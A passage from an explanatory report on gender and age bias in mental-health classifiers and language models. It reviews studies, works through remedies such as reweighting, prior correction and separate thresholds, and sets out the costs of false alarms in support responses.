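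Adding examples also narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, but not always in a useful way. With the shortest prompt, going from one example to three nearly closed the gap because the model missed more depressed women. The women's rate fell from 81% to 71%, while the men's barely changed. With five examples and the list of signs, the model wrongly flagged about 54% of healthy women and 61% of healthy men, which would make it useless for screening.

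### Stereotypes in emotion judgements

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that language models link emotions to gender. The researchers told five models, including a June 2023 version of GPT-4, to take the role of a man or a woman, and asked for the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 situations that real people had described. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women, and "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. In the male role, Llama 2 70B chose anger five times as often as in the female role, and Llama 2 13B chose pride more than seven times as often.

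The people who described the situations had also reported what they felt, so the team could check the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B. Dividing its true positive rate by its precision gives the number of times it chose an emotion divided by the number of times people reported it. For anger, the ratio was 1.8 when the model answered in the role of a man and 0.6 in the role of a woman. For sadness, the ratios were 1.0 and 2.1. The model's answers often did not match what people felt in these situations. This comparison cannot show whether men are angry more often in daily life, because the original survey asked everyone for an example of each of seven emotions.

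Asking a model to act as a man invites a stereotype, but asking it to assess someone's text may not. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to classification. They changed the person's gender in 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant differences between genders. GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 each showed one or two, in emotions such as doubt, pleasure and anticipation. None of the six showed a significant difference for anger or sadness.

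The results of Herbert and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the models with significant differences are biased. They found four significant differences in 155 tests, while chance alone would produce about eight at the 5% level if the tests were independent. None of the four would remain significant after correcting for the 26 emotions. The study does not show that the models are fair either, because it compared the total number of times a model chose each emotion for women and for men, which can miss differences that a comparison of pairs would find.

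The change of task is at least as likely to explain the different results as newer models having lost the stereotype. Both studies tested a version of Mistral 7B, which assigned clearly different emotions to men and women when it played a role, but not when it read a description.

Herbert and colleagues also tried to remove the differences in Mistral 7B. Telling it to disregard any gender bias had little effect, and giving it two sample descriptions with the same emotions for a man and a woman increased the number of significant differences from one to five. After further training on 100 other descriptions, each in a male and a female version with the same labels, no significant differences remained. Asking a model to reason step by step is not a reliable remedy either. When Young and Matthews did this, four of their five models changed their answers more often between the woman's and the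 man's version, and all five agreed less with human triage decisions.

### Which groups a model associates with a condition

In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and asked it to match each one with "women", "men" or the unrelated word "basketball". A second version replaced "women" and "men" with first names such as Kristin and Shawn. The table shows how often the model chose the female option when it chose a gender, alongside the share of women among 2,110 adults with ADHD at Dutch clinics.

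| Symptoms | "Women" or "men" | First names | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 80.4% | 38.5% | 59.2% |
| Hyperactive and impulsive | 72.3% | about 60% | 72.7% |
| Both | 93.1% | 60.7% | 61.3% |

Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the words "women" and "men" may trigger safeguards against bias, which then overcorrect. The order of the answers offers a simpler explanation. The prompt always listed "women" before "men", but when it used names, it listed the man's first. A model that tends to pick the first option would choose women more often with the words than with the names, which matches the results for all three kinds of symptoms. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge they cannot rule out an order effect. Reversing the order in half the prompts would test for one.

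Whether 60.7% counts as biased depends on the comparison. It matches the Dutch clinics, but studies have traditionally found 1.6 to 2 males with ADHD for every female, or a female share of 33% to 38%. In the task, the model also chooses which gender fits a symptom, while a classifier has to decide whether a particular person has the condition, so a model could match the clinics' gender ratio and still assess individual women badly.

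Keough compared language models' answers to the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, with US survey data from 2005 to 2018. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 each answered as imaginary patients from 120 groups, defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, which gave 28,800 responses in total. The figures below cover only cisgender patients, those whose gender matches their sex at birth, because the surveys do not identify transgender people.

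| Average PHQ-8 score | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveys | 3.44 | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| Imaginary patients | 7.41 | 6.57 | 0.84 |

The models reproduced the gender difference almost exactly but scored both genders about four points too high. They gave 18.2% of the imaginary patients a score of 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of people in the surveys. Auditing only the gender difference would miss this error. Scores are still too high compared with more recent survey data, but by about one point less.

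These scores show what the models infer about people from demographics alone. Keough did not test how much the same associations affect how a model classifies real messages, which contain much more evidence. A service could test this by adding the sender's age and gender to the prompt for half of a set of real messages and comparing error rates between the two halves.

### Results by age

Junias et al., Herbert et al., Plaza-del-Arco et al. and Keough all left age out of their comparisons, so we don't know whether Keough's models would reproduce the high rate of depression among today's teenagers as well as they reproduced the gender gap.

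In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a swap test to check whether the support a model offers depends on the person's identity. They removed demographic clues from conversations about emotional problems, then assigned the person different identities by age, gender, race, religion and socioeconomic status. GPT-4.1 rated each model's replies from 0 to 5 for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. Average scores for the identities with the best and worst replies differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 for GPT-5.1, but by 0.25 for Meditron3-70B, a medical model, and 0.289 for PsycoLLM, a mental-health model.

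Xiong and colleagues interpret the larger differences as bias, but even a difference of 0.289 is less than 6% of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of identities, even if only chance separates them. These summary figures combine several characteristics, so they do not isolate the effect of age. A high score for a supportive reply also does not mean that the model would recognise depression equally well at every age.

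The clearest age pattern comes from Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*. They tested five models with three prompts on 1,339 conversations between patients and clinicians. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and prompts.

| Age | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and under | 100 | 0.635 |
| 18–25 | 685 | 0.616 |
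| 26–35 | 307 | 0.558 |
| 36–45 | 138 | 0.496 |
| 46–60 | 105 | 0.495 |
| Over 60 | 4 | 0.364 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline in accuracy with age. Accuracy was 0.12 lower at ages 36 to 60 than at 18 to 25, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.19. The gender gap was smaller and less certain, with accuracy of 0.578 for women and 0.528 for men. The four people over 60 are too few to support any conclusion about old age.

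The labels make the age pattern hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini produced them by applying diagnostic criteria to symptoms that experts had marked in the conversations, so "accuracy" here means agreement with GPT-4o-mini. The other models may be worse at assessing older patients, or GPT-4o-mini may have labelled those patients less accurately. Older patients may also have conditions that are harder to tell apart at any age. The dataset includes experts' own ratings of depression severity. Comparing the models' severity ratings with the experts' in each age group would be a proper subgroup test.

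Young and Matthews attribute another difference mainly to age. When they removed names and gender but kept the patient's age, DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated the woman's version as less urgent 1.25 times as often as the man's. But both versions of a case give the same age, so age alone cannot create a difference between them. Either some other clue to gender remained in the text, or the difference arose by chance. A test that changes only the age would measure its effect directly.

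### How current the results are

None of these studies tested the generation of models that leading companies offer in December 2026. Junias and colleagues ran their depression test on GPT-4o-mini, which dates from July 2024, and the ADHD study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The more recent models tested, such as GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, date from the second half of 2025. Researchers tested these on descriptions of photographs, supportive replies, emergency cases and imaginary patients, so the results do not show how often the models miss depression in texts by real women and men.

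A newer model is not necessarily more consistent. In the emergency study, GPT-4.1-Nano, released in early 2025, changed the fewest answers, while the newer Nemotron-3-Super changed the most. Companies can also update a model without changing its name, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues warn about GPT-4. Developers therefore need to record the exact version, prompt and settings, and repeat both tests whenever any of these changes.

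## Correcting a classifier without erasing real differences

The right correction depends on what caused the gap. If a classifier misses distress in older men because its training data contains almost no older men, adjusting its scores won't supply the missing examples of how they write about distress. If it flags too many women because depressed women disclose a diagnosis more readily than depressed men, the data may already contain enough people and only need reweighting.

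| Cause of the gap | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data has few or no people from a group under one label | New data | Cases and controls from the same source |
| Labels are less accurate in one group | Better labels | A more trustworthy measure, at least for a sample of each group |
| The way people entered the dataset links group and label | Reweighting | Sound labels and people in every cell |
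| Base rates differ between the dataset and the users | Prior correction | Survey rates for each group |
| Error rates differ at a shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Enough labelled cases in each group |

New data and better labels come first, because the other three remedies rely on them.

### New data and better labels

Filling an empty cell in the group-by-label table requires data from new people. Cutting the other groups down to the size of the smallest is a poor substitute, and it barely helped the group with the worst classifier performance in Aguirre and colleagues' larger Twitter dataset.

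When annotators misread one group more often, developers can replace their labels with the writers' own mood tags. Smirnov and colleagues analysed 1.7 million tagged posts from nearly 148,000 people, so such labels can be plentiful. But these posts make up only about a quarter of the 6.6 million in the dataset, and people who tag their mood may differ from people who don't. A developer could train one classifier on writers' tags and another on annotators' guesses about the same posts, then test both against the writers' tags. If both show the same gap between women and men, the annotators did not cause it.

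### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting gives each person in the training data a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of the dataset that a cell would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has. The table applies the formula to the invented dataset of 420 people who disclosed depression and 420 random controls.

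| | Actual count | Count if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, depressed | 320 | 265 | 0.83 |
| Men, depressed | 100 | 155 | 1.55 |
| Women, control | 210 | 265 | 1.26 |
| Men, control | 210 | 155 | 0.74 |

During training, the program multiplies each person's contribution to the error by their weight. This weighting reduces the log odds ratio between gender and label from 1.16 to zero. The 100 depressed men now count as 155, but the evidence still comes from only 100 people. If a cell contained three older men, each with a weight of 10, the classifier would learn about the whole group from those three men's habits. If a cell is empty, its weight can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero.

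Like matching, these weights remove the real difference of 0.54 along with the artefact. A developer who wants to keep the real difference can put the population's shares in the numerator instead. If 16% of women and 10% of men are depressed, and there are equal numbers of women and men, then depressed women should hold 8% of the total weight, depressed men 5%, female controls 42% and male controls 45%. The weights are then 0.21, 0.42, 1.68 and 1.80, in the same order.

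#### Who pays for the standard weights

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out what the standard weights do to a logistic regression that knows each person's group. They shift the group's log odds by

log odds of the overall base rate − log odds of the group's base rate

Groups with a high base rate move down toward the overall rate, and groups with a low one move up. The smaller group moves further because the larger group largely determines the overall rate.

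The team then simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions. In one, a fifth of the people belonged to a group with a base rate of 13.5%, and the rest had a base rate of 10%. Reweighting lowered the smaller group's log odds by 0.26. The share of cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8% in that group and fell from about 41% to 39% in the other. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing came from the additional missed cases in the smaller group. Reweighting could have the same effect on teenage girls on a platform used mostly by adults.

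For every 10,000 people in the smaller group, the model missed 82 more cases. The published rates imply that it also raised about 72 fewer false alarms, which explains why overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Anyone who looked only at accuracy and the size of the gap would have seen an improvement with no drawback.

These simulations use correct labels and a model that receives group membership directly, and their AUC of 0.96 is higher than most text classifiers reach. If the model received proxies instead of a gender column, the shift in scores would be less predictable. The shift might even help if the labels were faulty. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors have overlooked many cases in one group, its recorded base rate is too low, and reweighting raises its scores.

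### Correcting scores for a different base rate

Prior correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. It extends the conversion for matched datasets, which multiplies a score's odds by the population's odds of depression, to datasets where the training base rate is not 50%. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, so the correction is

corrected log odds = log odds of the score − group's training log odds + group's target log odds

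Suppose the classifier trained on disclosed cases and random controls gives a man a score of 0.80, or log odds of 1.39. The men's training log odds are ln(100 / 210) = −0.74. If 10% of men on the platform are depressed, their target log odds are ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. Subtracting the training log odds from his score's log odds and adding the target log odds gives 1.39 + 0.74 − 2.20 = −0.07, or a probability of 0.48. A woman whose text contained equally strong evidence would score 0.93 before correction and 0.62 after. The remaining gap between them reflects the real difference in depression rates between men and women on the platform.

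The same calculation works for age. Suppose a depressed person is four times as likely as a healthy one to write a particular text. At current US rates of depression, a girl aged 12 to 19 who writes it has a 59% chance of being depressed, and a woman of 60 or over has a 32% chance.

Like that conversion, the correction assumes that depressed and healthy people in each group write the same way in the training data as on the platform. Data from people who announce a diagnosis probably violates this assumption, because they may write more openly about their feelings than other depressed people. Prior correction would then fix the base rate but still leave an overestimate of how much distress the classifier can detect. Training on old tweets, or on data with nobody over 60, creates the same problem.

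The formula also assumes that the model fully learned each group's base rate in the training data. If a model can't tell women's texts from men's, it uses the overall rate of 50% for everyone, and subtracting separate values for women and men corrects for a difference the model never learned. After standard reweighting, both genders have training log odds of zero in this dataset, so the value to subtract is zero. Using the original counts would correct for the same artefact twice. Checking calibration within each group afterwards, on new people, would reveal either mistake.

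### Subtracting a gender-only model

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on the voice recordings in DAIC-WOZ. Its model has two parts that are trained together. One receives only the speaker's gender, the other receives gender and voice, and a formula combines their outputs into a prediction. To correct this prediction, the program calculates what the model would predict if given the speaker's gender but no voice, and subtracts that from the full prediction.

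A gender-only model can learn only each gender's base rate. In the training data, 24 of 63 women and 19 of 79 men were depressed, which gives log odds of −0.49 and −1.15. Subtracting the gender-only model's output is therefore roughly the first half of prior correction, with no target rate added back. The match is not exact because the other part of the model also receives gender as an input and can detect it from the voice.

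Leaving out the target rate suits the test data, where depression is about equally common in women (7 of 24) and men (7 of 23). In a population where depression is more common in women, leaving out the rate would remove a real difference.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to two neural networks, STA and NetVLAD. Their published accuracy, F1 and ratios of flagging rates imply these counts:

| | Depressed women found (of 7) | Healthy women flagged (of 17) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Healthy men flagged (of 16) |
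|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, before | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| STA, after | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| NetVLAD, before | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| NetVLAD, after | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Before the correction, the STA model flagged women 2.64 times as often as men, and afterwards 0.72 times as often. For NetVLAD, the ratio fell from 1.92 to 0.75. Both ratios ended closer to 1, but the models now flagged men more often than women, although the two genders had almost the same rate of depression.

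After the correction, the accuracy gap between women and men narrowed from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3 for STA and from 3.4 to 0.7 for NetVLAD. In both cases, the change amounts to one more woman classified correctly. The STA model detected two fewer depressed women and two more depressed men, so its total stayed at seven. Both networks were tested on the same 47 people, including seven depressed people of each gender, so the results cannot establish that the method reduces errors.

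### Separate thresholds

Separate thresholds change only the score at which a service flags someone. In the bell-curve example, a shared threshold of a 16% chance of depression gave women higher true and false positive rates than men.

Lowering the men's threshold to 10% gives men the same error rates as women. Among 1,000 men, the service then finds 10 more of the 100 who are depressed and wrongly flags about 70 more of the 900 who are not. It also now flags a man with a 12% chance of depression but not a woman with the same chance. No pair of thresholds avoids this trade-off, because calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ.

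Separate thresholds work best when the classifier ranks people about equally well in each group. If its AUC is lower for older people, lowering their threshold until both groups have the same rate of missed cases will give older people a higher rate of false alarms. Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds as an alternative to reweighting when the aim is to equalise missed cases, but did not test them.

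Choosing a threshold also requires labelled cases. A threshold that equalises true positive rates between groups in a sample with 19 depressed men may not do so in a sample with 19 different men. Using a separate threshold for each combination of four age bands and two genders would require eight thresholds, and a developer should choose them on one set of people and test them on another.

### Training for the worst-served group

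Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while failing a small group. Worst-group training minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

loss = the largest of the groups' average errors

If the error is 0.60 for men and 0.45 for women, the next adjustment to the model depends only on the men's error. Once the women's error is larger, the adjustments depend only on that instead.

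Junias and colleagues applied this to Mental-RoBERTa on the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. They also tried a gap penalty, which adds a multiple of the difference between the groups' errors to the ordinary loss. A model can lower that penalty by reducing the worse group's error or by increasing the better group's. The false positive rates in the table again follow from the other two measures.

| | True positive rate, women and men | False positive rate, women and men | Balanced accuracy, women and men |
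|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53%, 39% | 8%, 5% | 0.73, 0.67 |
| Worst-group training | 82%, 73% | 35%, 32% | 0.73, 0.70 |
| Gap penalty | 81%, 77% | 63%, 65% | 0.59, 0.56 |

The gap penalty produced the smallest difference between genders in missed cases, under five points, but it also produced by far the worst classifier. The classifier flagged nearly two-thirds of healthy people, and balanced accuracy fell for both genders.

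With worst-group training, the model found nearly twice the share of depressed men, but false alarms among healthy men rose from 5% to 32%. A lower threshold for everyone would also have increased both. Before applying either method, the team cut each combination of gender and label to 19 people, which raised the share of depressed people from 23% to 50%. That alone would make a model flag more people. The published precision shows that the test data was balanced in the same way. Without results for ordinary training on the balanced data, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the worst-group loss.

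Worst-group training has a particular risk for age. If one age group's labels are wrong more often, its error stays high and training keeps concentrating on mistakes that no model could fix. The study did not include age.

### Removing traces of gender from the features

Adversarial training is meant to remove proxies while keeping signs of illness. Yang and colleagues used a network that compresses 88 voice features into a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. One output predicts depression from that layer, and another predicts gender. The training rewards the network for predicting depression well and gender badly, so the layer should lose information that reveals gender but not depression. A feature such as pitch may reveal both, in which case the training pushes the network both to keep it and to discard it.

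The best compromise between accuracy and equality used the 10 features most closely related to depression, after the adversarial step. Balanced accuracy was 65% for women and 63% for men, and the true positive rates differed by only 2.4 points.

However, the predicted rates no longer reflected the real difference in the data. The published test statistics imply that this model flagged 14 of 44 women and 20 of 63 men, or 32% of each, although 39% of the women and 22% of the men were depressed. With all 88 features, it flagged 48% of the women and 57% of the men, reversing the real difference between the sexes.

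The adversarial step only partly explains the loss of the real gender difference, because the classifier was still weak. With the balanced accuracies above and equal error rates for women and men, a 16-point difference in base rates would produce a gap of only about 5 points in predicted rates. Most of the real difference would therefore have disappeared from the predictions even if the network had kept all its information about gender.

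*Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms* used a simpler way to remove gender, the disparate impact remover, which replaces each value with the person's rank within their own gender. A woman who makes more calls than 80% of women gets the same value as a man who makes more calls than 80% of men. This removes ordinary differences in phone use between women and men, but it also removes any difference that exists because more women are ill. One way to keep that difference would be to rank people against only the healthy members of their own gender.

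### When a gap closes from the wrong side

The phone study classified 55 participants, 21 women and 34 men, as having good or poor mental health. With the disparate impact remover, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 15.85 points to 1.66. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, calls this step rebalancing and cites it as proof that developers can engineer fairness. But 61% of the narrowing came from a fall in men's accuracy, from 87.2% to 78.5%. Women's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 76.8%. The model classified about one more woman correctly and about three fewer men.

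False positives may have mattered more than overall accuracy. In *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, a positive result meant good mental health, so a false positive was a person in poor mental health whom the model classified as being in good mental health. The gap between women's and men's false positive rates fell from 33.4 points to 5.6. The study does not report the two rates separately, so readers cannot tell whose rate improved.

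In a larger example, *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* trained models to predict anxiety diagnoses from children's earlier medical notes. Across five age groups, the models missed girls with anxiety more often than boys, by an average of 9 percentage points. The boys' notes were about 500 words longer and came more often from specialist departments such as neurology. To even out the notes, the team removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary and retrained the models. The table shows the share of children with anxiety whom the models missed.

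| Age at diagnosis | Boys, before and after | Girls, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24%, 34% | 37%, 36% | 13, 2 |
| 8 | 58%, 42% | 62%, 42% | 4, 0 |
| 10 | 28%, 27% | 36%, 41% | 8, 14 |
| 12 | 28%, 39% | 36%, 48% | 8, 9 |
| 15 | 42%, 36% | 55%, 43% | 13, 7 |

The team reports a 27% reduction in the average gap. The largest reduction was at age 5, almost entirely because the model missed more boys with anxiety. At ages 8 and 15, the models missed fewer children of both sexes but raised more false alarms. Among healthy 8-year-old boys, false alarms rose from 14% to 44%. Averaged over the five ages, the girls' accuracy rose by 0.6 points and the boys' fell by 3.2, which closed the accuracy gap. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the age-5 test data contains only about 150 to 230 girls with anxiety.

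Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words did not help either, and the average gap in missed cases grew slightly. This fits the team's explanation that the notes differ in more than gendered words. If the gap comes from differences between the departments that write the notes, it should shrink when an auditor compares girls and boys from the same department. In that case, collecting more comparable notes would be a better remedy than deleting sentences.

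Dividing the better-served group's drop in performance by the total reduction in the gap shows how much of a correction's effect came from making that group worse off. A result of 0% means that the gap narrowed because the worse-served group improved, and 100% means that it narrowed only because the better-served group got worse. The result can exceed 100% if both groups get worse, as with the gap penalty. Some drop may be acceptable if the better-served group had an unfair advantage from faulty labels, but a developer should know about it before calling the classifier fairer.

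### Whether predictions should be independent of gender

The choice of remedy depends on what a corrected classifier should do, which is disputed. One view is that its output should not depend on gender at all. Hu and colleagues call the direct link between gender and depression spurious, and subtract it. The strongest reason for this view is that being a woman is not a symptom, so two people who write the same words should get the same score. And if women report symptoms more readily than men, adding back the gender difference found in a survey would build a labelling artefact into every score.

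Others argue that a classifier that ignores a real difference will miss more people in the group where illness is more common, as the reweighting simulations showed. Yang and colleagues therefore count it as a failure when their models lose the group differences in the labels. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that depression is about twice as common among women, so "spurious" is an odd word for the link between gender and depression. Cho goes further and argues that sex and gender are "parameters for precision care" and that developers should not try to remove their effects.

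Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two uses of gender. A classifier can use gender to interpret a signal, which prevents false alarms. In Cho's examples, a high voice may be normal for a woman, and a woman who stays close to home may be caring for children rather than withdrawing from people. A classifier can also use gender as a base rate, raising every woman's score because more women than men are depressed. Someone can accept the first use and reject the second, and Cho's examples do not show that the second is right.

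The paediatric study proposes that developers preserve genuine differences with biological causes, reduce those that come from circumstances such as where a patient receives care, and correct those that come from faulty measurement. Correcting for faulty measurement is sound, but a difference need not have a biological cause to be worth preserving. A better test is whether the difference lies in the illness or in how it was measured. If unemployment or caring for relatives makes depression more common in a group, the people affected are still ill, and a classifier that erases the difference will miss some of them.

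For gender, the choice changes who receives a flag much more than how many mistakes the classifier makes. In the bell-curve example, suppose the service replaces the separate base rates of 16% for women and 10% for men with a shared 13%, and still flags people at a 16% chance of depression. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it finds about seven fewer depressed women and six more depressed men. Overall, it misses one more depressed person and raises about four more false alarms. A service that prefers to treat identical texts the same way therefore loses little accuracy by using the shared rate, provided the text itself does not reveal gender.

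Age is a harder case than gender because the base rates are further apart. SAMHSA's figures for anxiety are 14.5% at ages 18 to 25 and 3.9% at 50 or older. Suppose the bell curves are the same as before, each age group has 1,000 people, and the classifier flags anyone with at least a 10% chance of anxiety. Using a shared base rate instead of one for each group, it would find about 11 fewer anxious young adults and seven more anxious older people. It would also raise about 27 more false alarms overall, with roughly 106 more among older people and 79 fewer among the young. Ignoring age therefore worsens the results more than ignoring gender, but this calculation assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for both age groups, and few studies have tested that on older people.

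## Deciding whether and how the output may guide personalised support

Percentages make it easy to forget how many people an error affects. A hypothetical service with 10,000 women and 10,000 men can illustrate this, using the rates from the worked example. Among the women, 16% are depressed, and the classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the other women. Among the men, 10% are depressed, and it finds 70% of them but wrongly flags 12% of the other men.

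| | Depressed, found | Depressed, missed | Healthy, flagged | Share of flagged people who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,280 | 320 | 1,680 | 43% |
| Men | 700 | 300 | 1,080 | 39% |

The classifier misses slightly more women than men in total, but only because more women are depressed. It misses 30% of depressed men and 20% of depressed women, and it is more likely to wrongly flag a healthy woman than a healthy man.

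Precision is even lower for older people because fewer of them are depressed. At the women's error rates and current US rates of depression, only 28% of flagged people aged 60 or over would be depressed. A service that treats every flag alike would therefore be wrong about most of the older people it contacts.

Repeated scoring adds false alarms. If the service ran the classifier every week and each week's errors were independent, 59% of healthy women and 40% of healthy men would be flagged at least once within four weeks. Real errors tend to recur in the same people, so the true figures would be lower, but weekly checks would still flag far more people than a single test would.

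### What each mistake costs

A helpline message is the least burdensome response. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that a separate detection system displays when a conversation touches on distress or self-harm. If users dismiss the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, and whether they use the resources doesn't affect their account. Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which is reasonable when a mistake only annoys someone for a few seconds.

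A banner shown to a healthy person can be correct. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm also covers fiction about suicide and people who ask how to help someone else. If women more often ask how to help a friend, they will see more banners even if the classifier makes no errors. Banner counts by gender are therefore a poor measure of who is in distress.

A change of tone is harder to judge because the user may not notice it. OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Users can't dismiss a change they haven't noticed, so complaints will reveal few of the false alarms. The new tone can also harm people the classifier flagged correctly. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies and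 clinicians, warn that a chatbot may abandon someone in a crisis by cutting off the conversation.

False alarms also take referral places away from people who are ill. If a clinic has 1,000 appointments and fills them at random from the 4,740 people flagged in the example, about 420 will go to people with depression and 580 to healthy people. About 1,560 other people with depression whom the classifier flagged will still be waiting.

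Calling a guardian by mistake is the most serious error, because the call can't be undone and may reveal something a teenager had chosen not to tell a parent. If the women's error rates applied to both girls and boys aged 12 to 19, only 36% of flagged boys would be depressed, compared with 59% of flagged girls, so nearly two in three calls about boys would be false alarms.

False positives can also harm some groups more than others, even when they are equally frequent in each group. Saltz and Leibowicz report that sending emergency services to someone's home is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital.

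### Matching the response to the score

A service can decide in advance how many false alarms it would accept to reach one person who needs help. If that number is k, the response is worthwhile when the chance of depression, p, satisfies

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The values of k below are invented, and a real service should choose its own with clinicians and users.

| Response | False alarms accepted per person reached | Lowest chance that justifies it |
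|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 50 | 2% |
| Change of tone | 10 | 9% |
| Referral | 4 | 20% |
| Call to a guardian | 1 | 50% |

The classifier in the example flags anyone with at least a 16% chance of depression, which is high enough to justify a message or a change of tone for everyone flagged. A referral is justified for the average flagged person but not for someone who scores 17%, and a call isn't justified even for the average flagged person. The same output can therefore be suitable for one kind of support but not another, so describing a classifier as "validated for personalised support" is incomplete unless the developer specifies the kind of support.

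Raising the threshold to 50% would make the call defensible, but the classifier would miss more depressed people. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, false alarms would drop to about 285 women and 143 men, and missed cases would rise to about 890 of the 1,600 depressed women and 680 of the 1,000 depressed men. The classifier would find 44% of the depressed women and 32% of the depressed men, a larger gap than at the lower threshold.

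### When the crisis is rare

Companies that watch for suicidal intent face much lower base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to a footnote, the system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations.

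If 0.15% of a million users are in crisis, that is 1,500 people. A detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 1,200 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. When crises are this rare, a gap in flags between groups consists almost entirely of false alarms. With false positive rates of 1.2% for women and 0.8% for men, women would get 43% more flags even if both groups had the same rate of crises.

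The estimate of 0.15% is sensitive to false positives. If the measuring system wrongly counted one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two thirds of the estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially.

Human review removes many false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the real crises and 10% of the false alarms, 1,140 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones would remain. But reviewers see only the cases the detector flags, so they can't find the 300 people in crisis it missed. They may also add a gender gap of their own, since annotators in the study by Smirnov and colleagues misread men's emotions more often than women's.

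A distress flag should not be treated as a prediction of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of a hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The other 96 or 97 may still need support, but they don't all need an emergency response.

### Five ways to handle age and gender

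#### Using them as inputs

Adding base rates helps more for age than for gender, but the gain depends on choosing the right rates. Saltz and Leibowicz note that men die by suicide at much higher rates, while women attempt it at much higher rates. A model labelled "suicide risk" would therefore raise women's scores if it learned from attempts and men's if it learned from deaths.

Cho's argument for considering sex and gender in design is stronger for planning support than for calculating the score. In one large insomnia trial Cho describes, women and men dropped out at almost the same rate but for different reasons. Men tended to find the programme slow or ineffective, while women tended to run out of time or miss human contact. Cho recommends short sessions that users can interrupt and the option of a human helper. A service can offer both to everyone without guessing anyone's gender.

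Telling a language model the user's gender creates a separate risk of biased replies. Cho describes a swap test by Rickman, who changed only the gendered words in 617 care records and asked models to summarise them. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men, but recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. A developer who adds gender to a prompt to personalise support should run this test on the replies as well as on the flags.

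Two details in Cho's review need correcting before anyone builds on them. The first is the claim that detection failed for men in the anorexia study because stigma left too few cases to learn from. The study, by Solans Noguero and colleagues, had only 50 ill men, but its models did better on men than on women, however one reads the published error rates. Cho may still be right about men who never write about the illness, but we can't tell from this study.

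Cho defines the disparate-impact ratio, a fairness check, as one group's performance divided by the other's, and treats 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. Cho gives 0.68 for the mobile-phone study, but dividing that study's accuracies for women and men gives 0.82, which would pass. The 0.68 probably compares how often the model gave each group a positive result. A check on accuracy alone is too weak to approve a classifier. The checklist in the review applies the ratio to accuracy, and the classifier in the worked example would pass easily, with accuracies of 80% for women and 86% for men, even though it wrongly flags 600 more women than men.

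#### Leaving them out

A service that ignores gender can explain its rule to everyone, although proxies for gender in the text will still have some influence. It also does not have to decide which base rate to use.

A company can leave gender out of the score and still record it, which matters because a company that never records age or gender can't calculate error rates by group. It could ask a sample of consenting users for both, store the answers separately from the classifier and use them only in audits.

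#### Setting thresholds by group

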